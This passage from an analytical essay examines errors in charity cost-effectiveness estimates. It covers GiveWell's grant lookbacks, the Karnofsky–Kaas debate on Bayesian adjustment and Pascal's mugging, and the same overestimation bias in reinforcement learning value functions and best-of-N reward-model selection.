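This comparison is weaker than a randomised trial, because other changes in a province could coincide with a net campaign. But it measures deaths directly, so it tests several links in the model at once. GiveWell also paid for interviews in five provinces, focusing on places where campaigns had had problems. Interviewees described fraud, favouritism and nets turned into log rafts. GiveWell judged the scale of these problems consistent with the losses already in its model.

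Four other lookbacks cover *technical assistance*, in which a charity helps a government run a health programme. GiveWell (2026) updated only the costs and the effect on coverage, and spent one or two weeks on each programme. In Tanzania, the share of clinics stocking a children's pneumonia drug rose from about 48% to 90%. GiveWell's staff describe that grant as about as cost-effective as expected, although the best guess in their model rose from 5x to 9x. The later estimate's 25th and 75th percentiles are 2x and 13x, so the increase may mean little.

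It is also hard to tell what Tanzania would have done without the grant, since the government already wanted more of the drug. Stocks of other medicines generally rose more slowly, which suggests the assistance helped. However, the supply of one comparison medicine, a combined pack of zinc and rehydration salts, is a poor guide to what would have happened to the pneumonia drug, because clinics could stock a close substitute for the pack.

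Even a programme's coverage can be uncertain. Evidence Action's surveys of an iron supplement programme in Indian schools showed the share of children taking the full dose rising by about 34 percentage points over two years, but government data showed a rise of 17 points. GiveWell couldn't explain the difference and gave both sources some weight.

### How far the estimates moved

The table compares the nine pairs of estimates. A ratio below 1 means that the later estimate is lower.

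| Programme | Estimate for the grant | Later estimate | Later ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A, Nigeria | 24x (2021) | 2x to 11x (July 2025) | 0.20, from deaths averted |
| Chlorine dispensers | 7x (2022) | About 2x (February 2026) | 0.29 |
| Iron supplements, India | 12x (2022) | 8x (January 2026) | 0.67 |
| Syphilis tests, Liberia | 14x (2022) | 12x (January 2026) | 0.86 |
| Malaria vaccine, three countries | 14x (2022) | 14x (January 2026) | 1.0 |
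| Malaria nets, DR Congo | Above 10x (2023) | About the same (May 2026) | About 1 |
| Pneumonia drug, Tanzania | 5x (2018) | 9x (January 2026) | 1.8 |
| Vaccination incentives, Nigeria | 11x (2020) | 25x (July 2025) | 2.3 |
| Fortified flour, India | 5x (2021) | 12x (May 2026) | 2.4 |

Some of these comparisons are loose. The later figure for dispensers is for a renewal in two of the three countries. The vaccine's original estimate is 12x in GiveWell's overview of technical assistance but 14x in its detailed report on that grant.

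The natural logarithms of the nine ratios have a standard deviation of 0.86, so a typical change is a factor of about 2.4. Their average is −0.12, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.88. If the changes are roughly lognormal and the nine grants are representative, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.46 to 1.7 for this average ratio and 1.8-fold to 5.2-fold for the typical change. Nine cases are too few to show whether GiveWell's estimates are usually too high, too low or about right.

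GiveWell had already discounted many of the inputs before making these grants. If its discounts were right on average, the ordinary mean of the ratios should be close to 1, even though their logarithms would average below zero. The mean is 1.17, with a standard error of 0.27, so there is no sign of a general bias. The results are slightly worse when weighted by grant size, because the dispensers grant was by far the largest. If each grant's size is multiplied by its earlier and later estimates, using 10x for the nets and about 5x for vitamin A now, the total falls by roughly 13%.

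Higher estimates tended to fall more. The highest, for vitamin A, fell by 80%, while both estimates at 5x roughly doubled. The correlation between the logarithm of the original estimate and the logarithm of the ratio is −0.56. A correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Without the vitamin A grant, the correlation would be −0.27. The September 2025 revision for dispensers shows the same pattern across countries. Malawi's estimate fell from 8x–9x to 5x and Uganda's from 6x–7x to 5x, while Kenya's stayed at 4x.

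This is what shrinkage predicts, but the evidence is limited. GiveWell picked the first two grants partly for their size and because the findings could inform upcoming decisions, and the technical assistance grants because they were its earliest, so the sample isn't random. The nine lookbacks also cover only a small share of its grants. It approved 131 in its 2025 grant year alone. The original estimates range only from 5x to 24x, so they can't show what happens to a plan whose estimate is hundreds of times higher than the rest.

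### An underestimate of cash transfers

Lookbacks only cover programmes that GiveWell has funded, so they miss good programmes that it rejected. Its revised estimate for cash transfers suggests that such mistakes can be large. In 2024 GiveWell estimated that the main programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, was three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. The estimate rose because GiveWell had reassessed the evidence, which it had not formally done since 2019, and not because the programme had changed.

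According to GiveDirectly, almost half of the increase came from benefits to people who received no money. A study in Kenya found that each $1,000 transferred generated about $2,500 of local economic activity. GiveWell had assumed that neighbours became slightly worse off. It now counts 42–48% of the spillovers found in the study, after cutting them by 40% for doubts about the result and by a further 20–30% for differences between places. Recipients also turned out to be poorer than GiveWell had assumed, and their gains lasted longer.

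The optimizer's curse gave no reason to expect the estimate for cash to fall, because GiveWell hadn't chosen cash for having the highest estimate. GiveWell had directed no money to GiveDirectly since 2015, so no renewal decision required it to review the estimate. An overestimate that attracts funding is more likely to be reviewed this way.

The revision also lowers the estimated value of other programmes relative to cash. A programme worth 10 times the old benchmark is worth 2.5 to 3.3 times as much as cash on the new estimate. The dispensers renewal, at 2 times the old benchmark, would be worth about half to two-thirds as much as cash.

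### Two models of the same grants

Another way to learn about errors is to have two organisations value the same grants. In 2022, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell each analysed a sample of the other's grants. Estimates from Coefficient Giving's model were 18% higher on average than GiveWell's for the same grants. The two organisations repeated the exercise with new samples in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026*, 2025).

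| Grants compared | Coefficient Giving's value ÷ GiveWell's, 2022 | Coefficient Giving's value ÷ GiveWell's, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's | Almost the same as in 2025 | 1.11 |
| Coefficient Giving's | 1.27 | About 3 |

The close agreement on GiveWell's grants is partly a coincidence. GiveWell discounts evidence more heavily but counts more secondary benefits, such as higher incomes from health programmes, and these differences nearly cancel. Coefficient Giving's grants include more research and policy work, whose estimated value depends on guesses about the chance of success and how long any benefit will last. GiveWell is more sceptical of those guesses.

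Selection probably explains some of the gap too. A funder is more likely to make a grant if its own model overestimates the grant's value, so each model should give relatively high estimates for its own organisation's grants. The results fit this, although different researchers worked on each side of the comparison and the samples changed between years.

Coefficient Giving gave the two organisations' views equal weight and raised its conversion factor from 1.18 to 1.6. It also updated its estimate of how much of GiveWell's benefit comes from health, which it values more highly relative to income than GiveWell does. These changes required no new evidence about the programmes themselves, but together they made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better by Coefficient Giving's standards and helped persuade it to commit $175 million for 2026.

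Disagreement between models is only a partial guide to error. Two models can agree on a grant and both be wrong, as they would have been about the dispensers if both had used Evidence Action's monitoring data. They can also disagree because they are built on different value judgments.

StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression in Africa with group therapy, is a contested example. In 2021 the Happier Lives Institute estimated that it was about 12 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. The institute's 2022 estimate, which added effects on other members of the household, was 9 times. GiveWell estimated about 2.3 times in March 2023. That November the institute lowered its figure to 3.7, nearly 70% below its 2021 estimate.

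The organisations still rank programmes very differently. A later report from the Happier Lives Institute estimates that treating depression at scale produces 40 to 49 *WELLBYs* per $1,000. One WELLBY is a one-point gain in life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, for one year. The report rates Fortify Health about half as cost-effective. GiveWell's estimates imply the reverse, with Fortify Health at 12x and StrongMinds at 2.3x. Better data could settle how long the benefits of therapy last, but not how much a gain in life satisfaction is worth compared with a higher income or a longer life.

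## The dispute over formal Bayesian adjustment

GiveWell marks down many of its inputs before making a grant, but it sets most of the discounts by judgement. Charity analysts have argued since 2011 about whether a formula would do better.

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky began the dispute with a post on the organisation's blog. He was responding to donors who estimated how much good each charity did from a chain of rough guesses, then gave to the one with the highest estimate. Karnofsky argued that such estimates need a large adjustment toward a prior, and that people can rarely calculate this adjustment well. He also thought the rough reductions people make instead can be far too small.

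### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Karnofsky's simplest example is a choice between two restaurants. One has 3 reviews averaging 5 stars, and the other has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Someone who looks only at the averages will pick the first, though the second is the safer choice. BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating site, corrects for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average of 3.66. That formula would give the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70.

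Charities have no equivalent of BeerAdvocate's 3.66 average. The right comparison for a deworming charity could be other deworming charities, all health charities, or everything people do to help others, and nobody knows the average for any of them. BeerAdvocate also gives no reason for using ten imaginary reviews, and Karnofsky recalls that its rankings changed dramatically when it lowered the number.

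David Barry showed in the comments how much depends on the prior. He started from an estimate of $100 per life saved by treating schistosomiasis, and assumed that this was at the top 5% mark for charities doing such work. If the middle 95% of those charities differ by a factor of 10,000, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of 10, the figure is about $260. (Barry later noticed that he had left out the adjustment to the $100 itself.)

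Karnofsky therefore prefers to state his intuition openly and let others criticise it. He thinks his brain draws on far more experience than he could name and justify, so a formal prior would often be less accurate. He concedes that trusting one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants.

### Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky applied his view to a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. The threat is almost certainly empty, but a donor who multiplies the probability of harm by its size would have to hand over the money, because the mugger can always name enough victims to outweigh any fixed amount of doubt.

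In Karnofsky's model, the values of possible actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that an action is worth X, but so roughly that its true value could easily be 0 or 2X. The error therefore has a standard deviation of X, and the shrinkage formula for bell curves gives

posterior mean = X / (X² + 1)

This is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. For claims above 1, the promise is worth less as the mugger promises more. Karnofsky finds this intuitive and says he would worry more about a threat to harm one person than about a threat to harm 100.

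A donor who assumes that the mugger's claim of X is 99.99% likely to be worthless still values it at 0.0001X, which grows with the claim. For a claim of 1 million, that leaves 100, while Karnofsky's formula leaves 0.000001. The two methods agree at a claim of 100, and the 99.99% cut is harsher for smaller claims. Karnofsky objects to choosing a percentage without considering how rough the estimate is, how strong the prior is and how far apart the two are.

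He made the same complaint about *Probing the Improbable*, which argues that its conclusions would matter even if there were a 90% chance that its argument was badly flawed. Toby Ord, a co-author, replied that the paper's method is consistent with Bayes's rule. He said its prior is neither normal nor lognormal, and that neither shape is right for the mugger's case.

### Why larger claims count for less

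Karnofsky's result depends heavily on the assumption that the error grows as fast as the claim. If the error stayed at 1, the posterior mean would be X/2, and the mugger could win by naming a bigger number. Ord doubted that the error should grow so quickly, and suggested X/2 or √X. With an error of X/2, the posterior mean still rises and then falls, but it peaks at 1 instead of 0.5. With an error of √X, it rises toward 1 without reaching it. If the error grows more slowly than √X, the posterior mean grows without limit as the mugger promises more.

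Karnofsky defends the assumption in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. He thinks a back-of-the-envelope estimate is about equally likely to be worthless whatever its size, and an error proportional to the estimate keeps that chance constant. Neyman's example of trials with unknown noise gives this some support, since a very high result there was a sign of a noisy trial. But if large estimates aren't really noisier, assigning them a larger error counts the same suspicion twice, because the prior already makes large values unlikely.

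Steven Kaas wrote the most detailed reply, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI and seeks donations itself, paid for it. Kaas points out that an estimate provides little evidence in Karnofsky's model. If the standard deviation of the error equals the estimate, X, then that estimate is only 1.65 times as likely when the action is worth X as when it is worth nothing. This ratio seems generous for a mugger's claim, but it is too low for an analysis that would rarely produce such a high estimate for an ordinary plan.

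The main result can hold even if the bell-curve prior, which critics often blamed for it, is replaced with a heavier-tailed one. The table gives posterior means for four combinations of prior and error. Both power laws have a minimum of 1.

| Estimate | Bell-curve prior, error as large as the estimate | Power-law prior (index 1.5), error as large as the estimate | Power-law prior (index 0.8), error as large as the estimate | Power-law prior (index 1.5), twofold error |
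|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 9.8 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3.0 | 18 | 620 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 3.0 | 86 | 620,000 |

With an index of 1.5 and an error as large as the estimate, the posterior mean stays close to the prior mean of 3, because such a rough estimate contains almost no information. With an index of 0.8, the prior mean is infinite, and the posterior mean grows without limit as the estimate and its error grow. The change happens at an index of 1, which fits Karnofsky's guess that his conclusions hold whenever the chance of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises.

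The last column shows the results for the same heavy-tailed prior when the estimate is usually right to within a factor of two. An estimate of 1 million is then adjusted to about 620,000 instead of 3. Anyone who uses Karnofsky's formula against a real charity therefore has to show that the estimate for that charity is nearly uninformative, and the size of the estimate alone doesn't establish that.

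Karnofsky also applies the model to the logarithm of value, where the result is weaker. Suppose that true values are lognormal with a spread of one order of magnitude, and that an estimate of 10^n has an error of n orders of magnitude. The posterior mean then peaks at about 22, for an estimate of roughly 470, and falls back toward the prior mean of 14. A mugger gains nothing by exaggerating beyond that point, but even an extreme claim leaves the posterior mean above the prior mean.

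Independent checks raise the limit in Karnofsky's original model. If K separate estimates all equal X, each with an error of X, the posterior mean is KX/(K + X²), which peaks at half the square root of K. The peak is 0.5 with one estimate, 1 with four, and 5 with a hundred. Karnofsky uses this to explain why GiveWell examines a charity from many angles before recommending it. He warns that formal cost-effectiveness estimates are usually far from independent, since they tend to share data and assumptions.

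Kaas replies that the strength of the evidence matters, not the number of sources. Two observations that are each twice as likely if a plan is good as if it is bad count as much as one that is four times as likely. Repeated checks of one step in a plan are of limited use if the other steps remain uncertain.

### How sceptical the prior can be

Carl Shulman argued in the comments on GiveWell's second post that a bell-curve prior conflicts with history. Vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving spending in rich ones. Under a bell curve, the chance that a charity is seven standard deviations above the median is one in hundreds of billions. Someone with that prior could never believe, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination did far more good than typical charity, because a hoax would always be more likely.

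Karnofsky agreed that nobody should literally hold a bell-curve prior over lives saved, but said a lognormal one is defensible. A lognormal prior avoids Shulman's first objection if it is wide enough. If its standard deviation is one order of magnitude, about 1 charity in 1,900 is at least 100 times as good as the one at the 90th percentile, compared with about 1 in 15 million if it is half an order of magnitude. Ord thinks even a lognormal has too thin a tail to allow for smallpox vaccination and the Green Revolution, and that it wrongly rules out charities that do harm.

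Shulman's second argument concerns the far future. If humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting for a very long time and settling other stars, some efforts to prevent extinction, such as tracking asteroids, have enormous expected value. A lognormal prior makes such value practically impossible. If its spread is one order of magnitude, the chance that a charity is 10^30 times as good as the median is below 1 in 10^190. Anyone who accepted this prior would have to conclude that humanity won't last long or won't spread far. Shulman considers that absurd, since nobody can learn the fate of civilisation from an intuition about charities.

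Karnofsky (2014) later answered in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* that his prior was always about the expected value that a better-informed analysis would give an action, not about outcomes. He compares this to an amateur's 100 investments, several of which may make enormous gains even though each had a poor expected return. Similarly, the future could be immensely valuable without any particular donation having an extraordinary expected effect on it.

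This answers Shulman only if ordinary good deeds also have enormous effects on the far future. Kaas estimated, on very loose assumptions, that saving a life in a poor country might speed up economic growth and so bring forward the settlement of space, but only by about 25 milliseconds. Delaying settlement by a whole year would lose about as much value as a one-in-several-billion chance of extinction. If these figures are even roughly right, ordinary aid affects the far future much less than a modest reduction in the risk of extinction would. Karnofsky therefore needs some other reason to think that no donor can reduce that risk cheaply.

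Kaas also asks how low a prior anyone really holds, using the example of a magic coin that always lands heads if people can prevent the loss of an enormous future, and is otherwise fair. Forty heads in a row would raise the odds that they can by a factor of about a trillion. Someone who would then change their mind can't have started with odds much longer than a trillion to one against it.

He then treats real proposals as all-or-nothing bets. Astronomers spent roughly $100 million ruling out an imminent asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction. By his calculation, each $10,000 saved, in expectation, about one present-day life plus a ten-billionth of humanity's future. Aid saved a life for about $1,000, so the asteroid programme did better if that future is worth more than about ten times the lives of everyone now alive.

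For research on AI risk, Kaas cites a talk that estimated eight present-day lives saved per dollar. The research would still match aid if that estimate had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. But treating the estimate as either right or worthless makes it look more robust than it is. The advantage would also disappear if four inputs were each ten times too high, which could happen without any of them being absurd.

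Karnofsky says he never meant to rule out charities that work on extinction risks and has long considered them promising. He rejects the step from "I'm not confident enough to put the chance below one in a million" to "this donation is overwhelmingly valuable". Kaas agrees that donors shouldn't support the first charity to name a big enough number. They still disagree about how strong the case for such a charity has to be.

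### Formula or judgement

Ord thought that Karnofsky had conflated two questions, whether to choose the option with the highest expected value and how to calculate that value. A donor should maximise expected value, but only after calculating it correctly, which includes adjusting for the prior. Karnofsky does want to maximise expected good, but he objects to treating a raw estimate as the expected value.

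Dario Amodei, who wrote the mathematics for Karnofsky's post, replied in the comments on GiveWell's site that this is more than a technicality. He compared explicit expected-value calculations to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth, which is valid in principle but hopeless in practice. He wrote the formula to show that a raw estimate can mislead, and thinks using it to calculate a precise correction is much harder because too many of the inputs are unknown.

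Jonah Sinick, the volunteer who had re-estimated the cost of deworming, objected that intuition handles large differences badly. If the true values of charities differ by many powers of ten, nearly all the value is in the top group, and a donor who can't feel the difference between 1,000 and 100,000 will miss it. He wanted donors to combine explicit calculation with expert opinion and practice at forecasting. Amodei doubted that such practice would help, and said that anyone who could forecast reliably should be able to get rich on the stock market.

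Beckstead agreed that analysts should correct for regression to the prior, but thought the best available expected-value calculation should be by far the most important input to a large philanthropic decision.

Karnofsky's comparison of bednets and deworming relied on considerations that a formula tends to leave out. He trusted the case for nets more because deaths are easier to count than chronic illness, because several trials and national campaigns had similar results, and because malaria has obvious symptoms. Each reason affects how far off the estimates might be, but he couldn't see how to turn any of them into a number. Barry still thought it was worth trying, since writing down a model can show what people disagree about and how much the disagreement matters.

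Another commenter cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that crude linear formulas often predict better than experts' overall judgements because the formulas are consistent. Karnofsky accepted that this happens in some cases, but said that a simple scoring rule is very different from an expected-value calculation full of guesses. This distinction is fair, but it also weakens the case for intuition, because a donor could score every charity on the same few features, such as the quality of its trials and the number of independent checks, without estimating its value or relying on a gut feeling.

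### Is it Bayesian at all?

*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019) sets out former GiveWell analyst Chris Smith's objection to formal Bayesian adjustment. He considers it a *wrong-way reduction*, David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that requires something people don't have, in this case a prior. Smith thinks shrinkage may be excellent for an organisation with plenty of past estimates and precise measurements of the results. Most charitable programmes have neither, and many of the causes donors care about are too new to have any record.

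Smith also criticizes Karnofsky's intuitive version. A prior doesn't need a good justification to be used in a calculation, so anyone who can draw their prior can do the arithmetic. If Karnofsky can rarely do this, Smith suspects that his intuitions aren't really priors. Smith thinks Karnofsky is just being sensible under poorly understood uncertainty, and that calling this Bayesian wrongly suggests there is a general mathematical method for critical thinking.

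Smith has a similar complaint about what he calls hazy probabilities. He tries to estimate the chance that someone will emulate a whole human brain on a computer in his lifetime. His first thought is 1 in 10,000, his second is 1 in 100, and he settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. Nothing he knows favours one of these estimates over another, yet the choice between them could make a plan whose value depends on that probability look 100 times better or worse.

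His criticism of false precision is convincing, and the deworming dispute illustrates it, since most of GiveWell's best guess for the gain in income comes from the prior. But refusing to state a prior doesn't avoid the problem. If a funder cares only about average results and turns down a plan with an estimate of 300 for one reliably worth 20, it is treating the first plan as worth less than 20, a discount of more than 93%. Writing this discount down at least lets others check whether the funder treats similar plans in the same way.

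Coverage Critic offers no replacement formula. Smith recommends distrusting models outside the range where people have tested them, looking for plans that seem good under several models, and funding work whose results donors can observe.

### Ranking by a low percentile

Noah Haber, one of the winners of a GiveWell contest for criticism of its work, proposed a rule that needs no prior. GiveWell would describe its uncertainty about every input, simulate the range of possible results, and rank programmes by a low point in that range, such as the 20th percentile. A programme with a noisy estimate would then need a much higher best guess to outrank one with a precise estimate.

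Salisbury, replying for GiveWell, argues that this would over-correct. Most of GiveWell's inputs already include a sceptical adjustment, so a percentile rule would count many of the same doubts twice. For example, GiveWell keeps 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements and only 13% of the effect of deworming on income. But it takes the effect of seasonal malaria drugs nearly at face value, because the trials were good and had consistent results.

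Kaas had raised a general version of this problem years earlier. An estimate may already include its author's prior, in which case a reader who shares that prior should not adjust the estimate.

Plans A and B from the earlier shrinkage example show when Haber's rule works. Plan A is estimated at 100 with an error of 20, and plan B at 150 with an error of 100. Their 20th percentiles are about 83 and 66, reasonably close to their posterior means of 90 and 64. If GiveWell had already shrunk plan B's estimate to 64, taking the 20th percentile of the resulting distribution would reduce it again, to about 33.

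The rule also ignores how much true values vary. If plan B came from a field where true values have a standard deviation of 200, its posterior mean would be 130, but its 20th percentile would still be 66, so the rule would wrongly choose plan A. The result also depends on what the simulation includes. If it includes luck as well as estimation error, a grant with a 10% chance of returning 30,000 times its cost has a 20th percentile of zero, even if the 10% estimate is well supported.

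Salisbury says that GiveWell could instead remove its adjustments and shrink each final estimate toward a prior for that kind of programme. GiveWell prefers to adjust the inputs, because its staff have a better sense of how much deworming could plausibly raise incomes than of how cost-effective a deworming programme should be.

GiveWell admits that it hasn't always been sceptical enough. Differences between countries in its bednet estimates depended heavily on data about mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, which it now thinks are mostly noise. It also doesn't expect ever to find out whether Haber's approach would be better, since it rarely observes true values and the nine lookbacks are too few. Neither approach helps if the structure of the model is wrong, since a simulation covers only the inputs someone thought to include.

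### Cluster thinking

Karnofsky's broader alternative is *cluster thinking*, which means looking at a decision from several perspectives and limiting the influence of the very uncertain ones. He contrasts it with *sequence thinking*, in which a planner makes a best guess at each step of a single argument and accepts the conclusion.

His 2014 paper tries to make the idea more precise. Each model i gives an expected value e for an action, along with an uncertainty u about how far that figure would move if someone improved the model. If the models' errors are independent and follow bell curves, the combined estimate is

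(sum of e/u² over all models) / (sum of 1/u² over all models)

Karnofsky applies this to two bets that each seem to have a 50% chance of paying $100. One depends on a fair coin, and the other on whether a little-known business goes public. Suppose the investor's past record suggests an average loss of $10 on such bets, with an uncertainty of $20. If the $50 estimate for the coin has an uncertainty of $1, combining it with the past record still gives about $50. If the $50 estimate for the business has an uncertainty of $100, combining it with the same record gives a loss of about $8. The investor should take the first bet and refuse the second.

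The same reasoning gives Karnofsky an answer to the mugger that doesn't need a thin-tailed prior. He wants to be someone who would pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, even if N is astronomically large, but would refuse a stranger who claims to offer the same chance. In his model the stranger's claim is so uncertain that it barely changes the view that handing money to strangers rarely does much good.

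But Karnofsky added a note to the paper explaining that it uses medians because very heavy tails produce unrealistically high means. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to maximise expected value. For example, a power-law prior with an index of 0.8, a minimum of 1 and a cutoff at 10^49 has a median of 2.4 but a mean of about 25 billion. With this prior, a planner who would ignore the mugger when using medians might still pay when using means.

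Combining models doesn't always limit the influence of an extreme one. Suppose a planner gives 99% probability to a model that values plan A at 10 and plan B at 5, and 1% to a model that values plan A at 10 and plan B at 1 million. The average value of plan B is then about 10,005, so a planner who maximises expected value across the models will choose plan B almost entirely because of a model that is probably wrong. A mixture of a lognormal and a power-law prior behaves the same way at very high estimates.

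Karnofsky's formula avoids this by treating each model as a noisy measurement of the same quantity, so a very uncertain model gets almost no weight. That makes sense for two rough estimates of one plan's value, but less sense for rival theories of how the world works. One of those theories may be right, and the correct way to find the expected value is then to average their estimates, weighted by each theory's probability.

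A planner could instead let each perspective vote on what to do. The 1% model would then have little influence, whether its estimate for plan B was 11 or 1 million. But because voting ignores how much is at stake, it would sometimes reject an excellent plan. Even if pooling models makes forecasts more accurate, that doesn't show that voting leads to better decisions.

### Planning ahead to refuse

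In the dialogue *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) looks for a way to refuse the mugger without abandoning expected value. Pascal has just sold his wallet, worth 1 unit to him, for a promise of 10^18 days of happy life. He put the chance that the mugger was honest at 10^-16, so he expected a return of 100. His friend Arnauld points out that Pascal is likely to misjudge such tiny probabilities and advises him to plan now for the mistakes he will make at the next mugging.

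In the first model, half of all muggers have a 10^-16 chance of being honest and half have a 10^-20 chance, but Pascal can't tell them apart and guesses at random. The mugger asks for his guess and then offers a prize that, by that guess, seems worth 1.5 times the wallet. If Pascal guesses 10^-16, his guess is twice the true average probability, so the offer is worth 0.75 times the wallet and he should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10^-20, the mugger has to promise a far larger prize, and the offer is worth about 7,500 times the wallet. Pascal should therefore refuse the muggers who seem more honest and accept offers from those who seem less honest.

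Pascal objects that he would ignore guesses he knew to be random. In his second model, Arnauld therefore assumes that Pascal's judgement has some value. The true probabilities in this model centre on 10^-16 with a spread of two orders of magnitude, and Pascal's estimates have an error of three orders. Russell calculates that Pascal should then divide an estimate of 10^-12 by 225, which would be enough for him to refuse an offer of 100 times the wallet's value.

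The stated assumptions don't support that figure. The median true probability is nearly 600 times lower than the estimate, but expected value depends on the mean. A small chance that the true probability is far higher raises the mean to about 2.6 × 10^-12, so Pascal should value the offer more highly than the estimate implies. He should discount only estimates above about 4 × 10^-12, and he should discount an estimate of 10^-10 by a factor of about 9, rather than the roughly 5,000 that Russell gives.

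Russell's main conclusion still holds after the correction. Any discount of this kind is finite, so a mugger who knows the discount can offer a prize large enough to overcome it. Planning ahead can protect Pascal from some bad offers, but not all. Karnofsky's formula does protect him because it makes the promise less credible as the prize grows, whereas in Russell's models Pascal's error has nothing to do with the size of the prize.

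According to *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why credibility should fall in this way. At most about one person in N can control what happens to N people, so the chance that Pascal is in that position should shrink roughly in proportion to N. The expected harm from refusing the mugger then stops growing as the threat gets larger.

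Kaas finds the argument plausible but doesn't think it settles the puzzle, because nobody is certain that this way of reasoning about one's own position is correct. Suppose Pascal is 99% sure it is. In the remaining 1%, the mugger's credibility may not fall as N rises, and a large enough threat will again outweigh the price of the wallet.

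## Value estimates inside AI planners

An AI planner may compare thousands of actions or answers in seconds, whereas the funders in the previous sections compare dozens of plans and their staff can spend weeks on each. The planner can rarely follow each option to its final result, so it scores them with a learned estimator and picks the one with the highest score. In a game, the estimator is usually a *value function*, which predicts the total future reward from a position or a move. For a language model, it is often a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts how much people would like an answer. Both make errors, so the highest score is usually an overestimate.

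### Overestimation in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. *Q-learning*, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q of the value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took toward a target:

target = r + γ × (highest Q among the actions available next)

Here r is the reward the program just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

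Taking the highest Q brings the optimizer's curse into every update. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated its size for a simple case. Suppose that n actions are equally good, and that their errors are independent and evenly spread between −ε and ε. The highest estimate is then too high, on average, by

ε × (n − 1) / (n + 1)

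With five actions, the bias is two-thirds of the largest possible error. The bias disappears if the best action is so far ahead that errors can't make another action look better. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation, where several moves are often about equally good, than in board games, where few moves are.

A charity's overestimate usually stays in one spreadsheet, but Q-learning passes each inflated value on to the states before it. Suppose that taking the maximum adds an average bias of c at every step, and that each target also inherits the bias B of the next state. Then B = γ × (c + B), which gives

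B = c × γ / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the accumulated bias is 99 times c.

Overestimated values lead a program to choose the wrong actions only when some are inflated more than others. Thrun and Schwartz considered a program with five possible actions that has to learn a 60-step route to a goal worth 1. Its values should rise with each step toward the goal, but far from the goal they rise so slowly that a small bias can reverse their order. In the worst case they analysed, errors larger than about ±0.009 make learning fail, whatever the value of the discount factor γ. They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal past an obstacle, and even with the best estimator they tried, learning failed completely once γ reached 0.98. In one of the less successful versions, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no reward was larger than 1.

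### One estimator chooses, another scores

In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt proposed keeping two sets of value estimates and training them on different experience. The algorithm uses one set to choose the next action and the other to estimate that action's value. As with splitting data, the second set's estimate for the chosen action is right on average if the two sets' errors are independent.

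This score can underestimate the best action's value, because the chosen action isn't always the best one. In Smith and Winkler's example with a gap of 1, a double estimator would average 0.68, which is the correct average for the plans the planner picks but is too low for the best plan, worth 1. Van Hasselt acknowledges that the method sometimes underestimates.

The idea became widely known through work on video games. DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, had learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that DQN overestimated its future scores in all 49 games they tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its actual scores fell as its value estimates rose sharply.

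Their fix, Double DQN, changes one step. The current network chooses the next action, and an older copy of the network, which DQN already kept for other reasons, estimates that action's value. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. When games started from positions taken from human play, it rose from 47.5% to 88.4%. But while Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games, it scored lower in 18, and both scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

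Van Hasselt and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the overestimate that holds even when the errors are correlated. If m actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimates add up to zero and have an average square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions with a root-mean-square error of 3, the overestimate is at least 1.

An older copy of a network tends to make the same errors as the current one. If two estimators have equally large, normally distributed errors with correlation ρ, scoring the first estimator's choice with the second leaves a fraction ρ of the inflation. At ρ = 0.9, the second estimator removes only a tenth of it. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) report in *Deep Double Q-learning* that overestimation persists in Double DQN for this reason. Their algorithm trains two estimators on different samples of experience and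 uses each to score the other's choices. It reduced overestimation more than Double DQN did and beat it on 47 of 57 games, even though the two estimators still share most of one network.

### Best-of-N selection

A language model can produce as many candidates as a planner's compute budget allows. In *best-of-N* selection, the model writes N answers to the same request, a reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model's scores to train the language model itself to write high-scoring answers.

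If true values and errors are independent and both follow bell curves, adding candidates always raises the expected true value of the one with the highest score. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, the top scorer among ten candidates scores 2.2 on average and is worth 1.1, while the top scorer among 1,000 scores 4.6 and is worth 2.3. The planner should therefore halve the score to estimate the true value.

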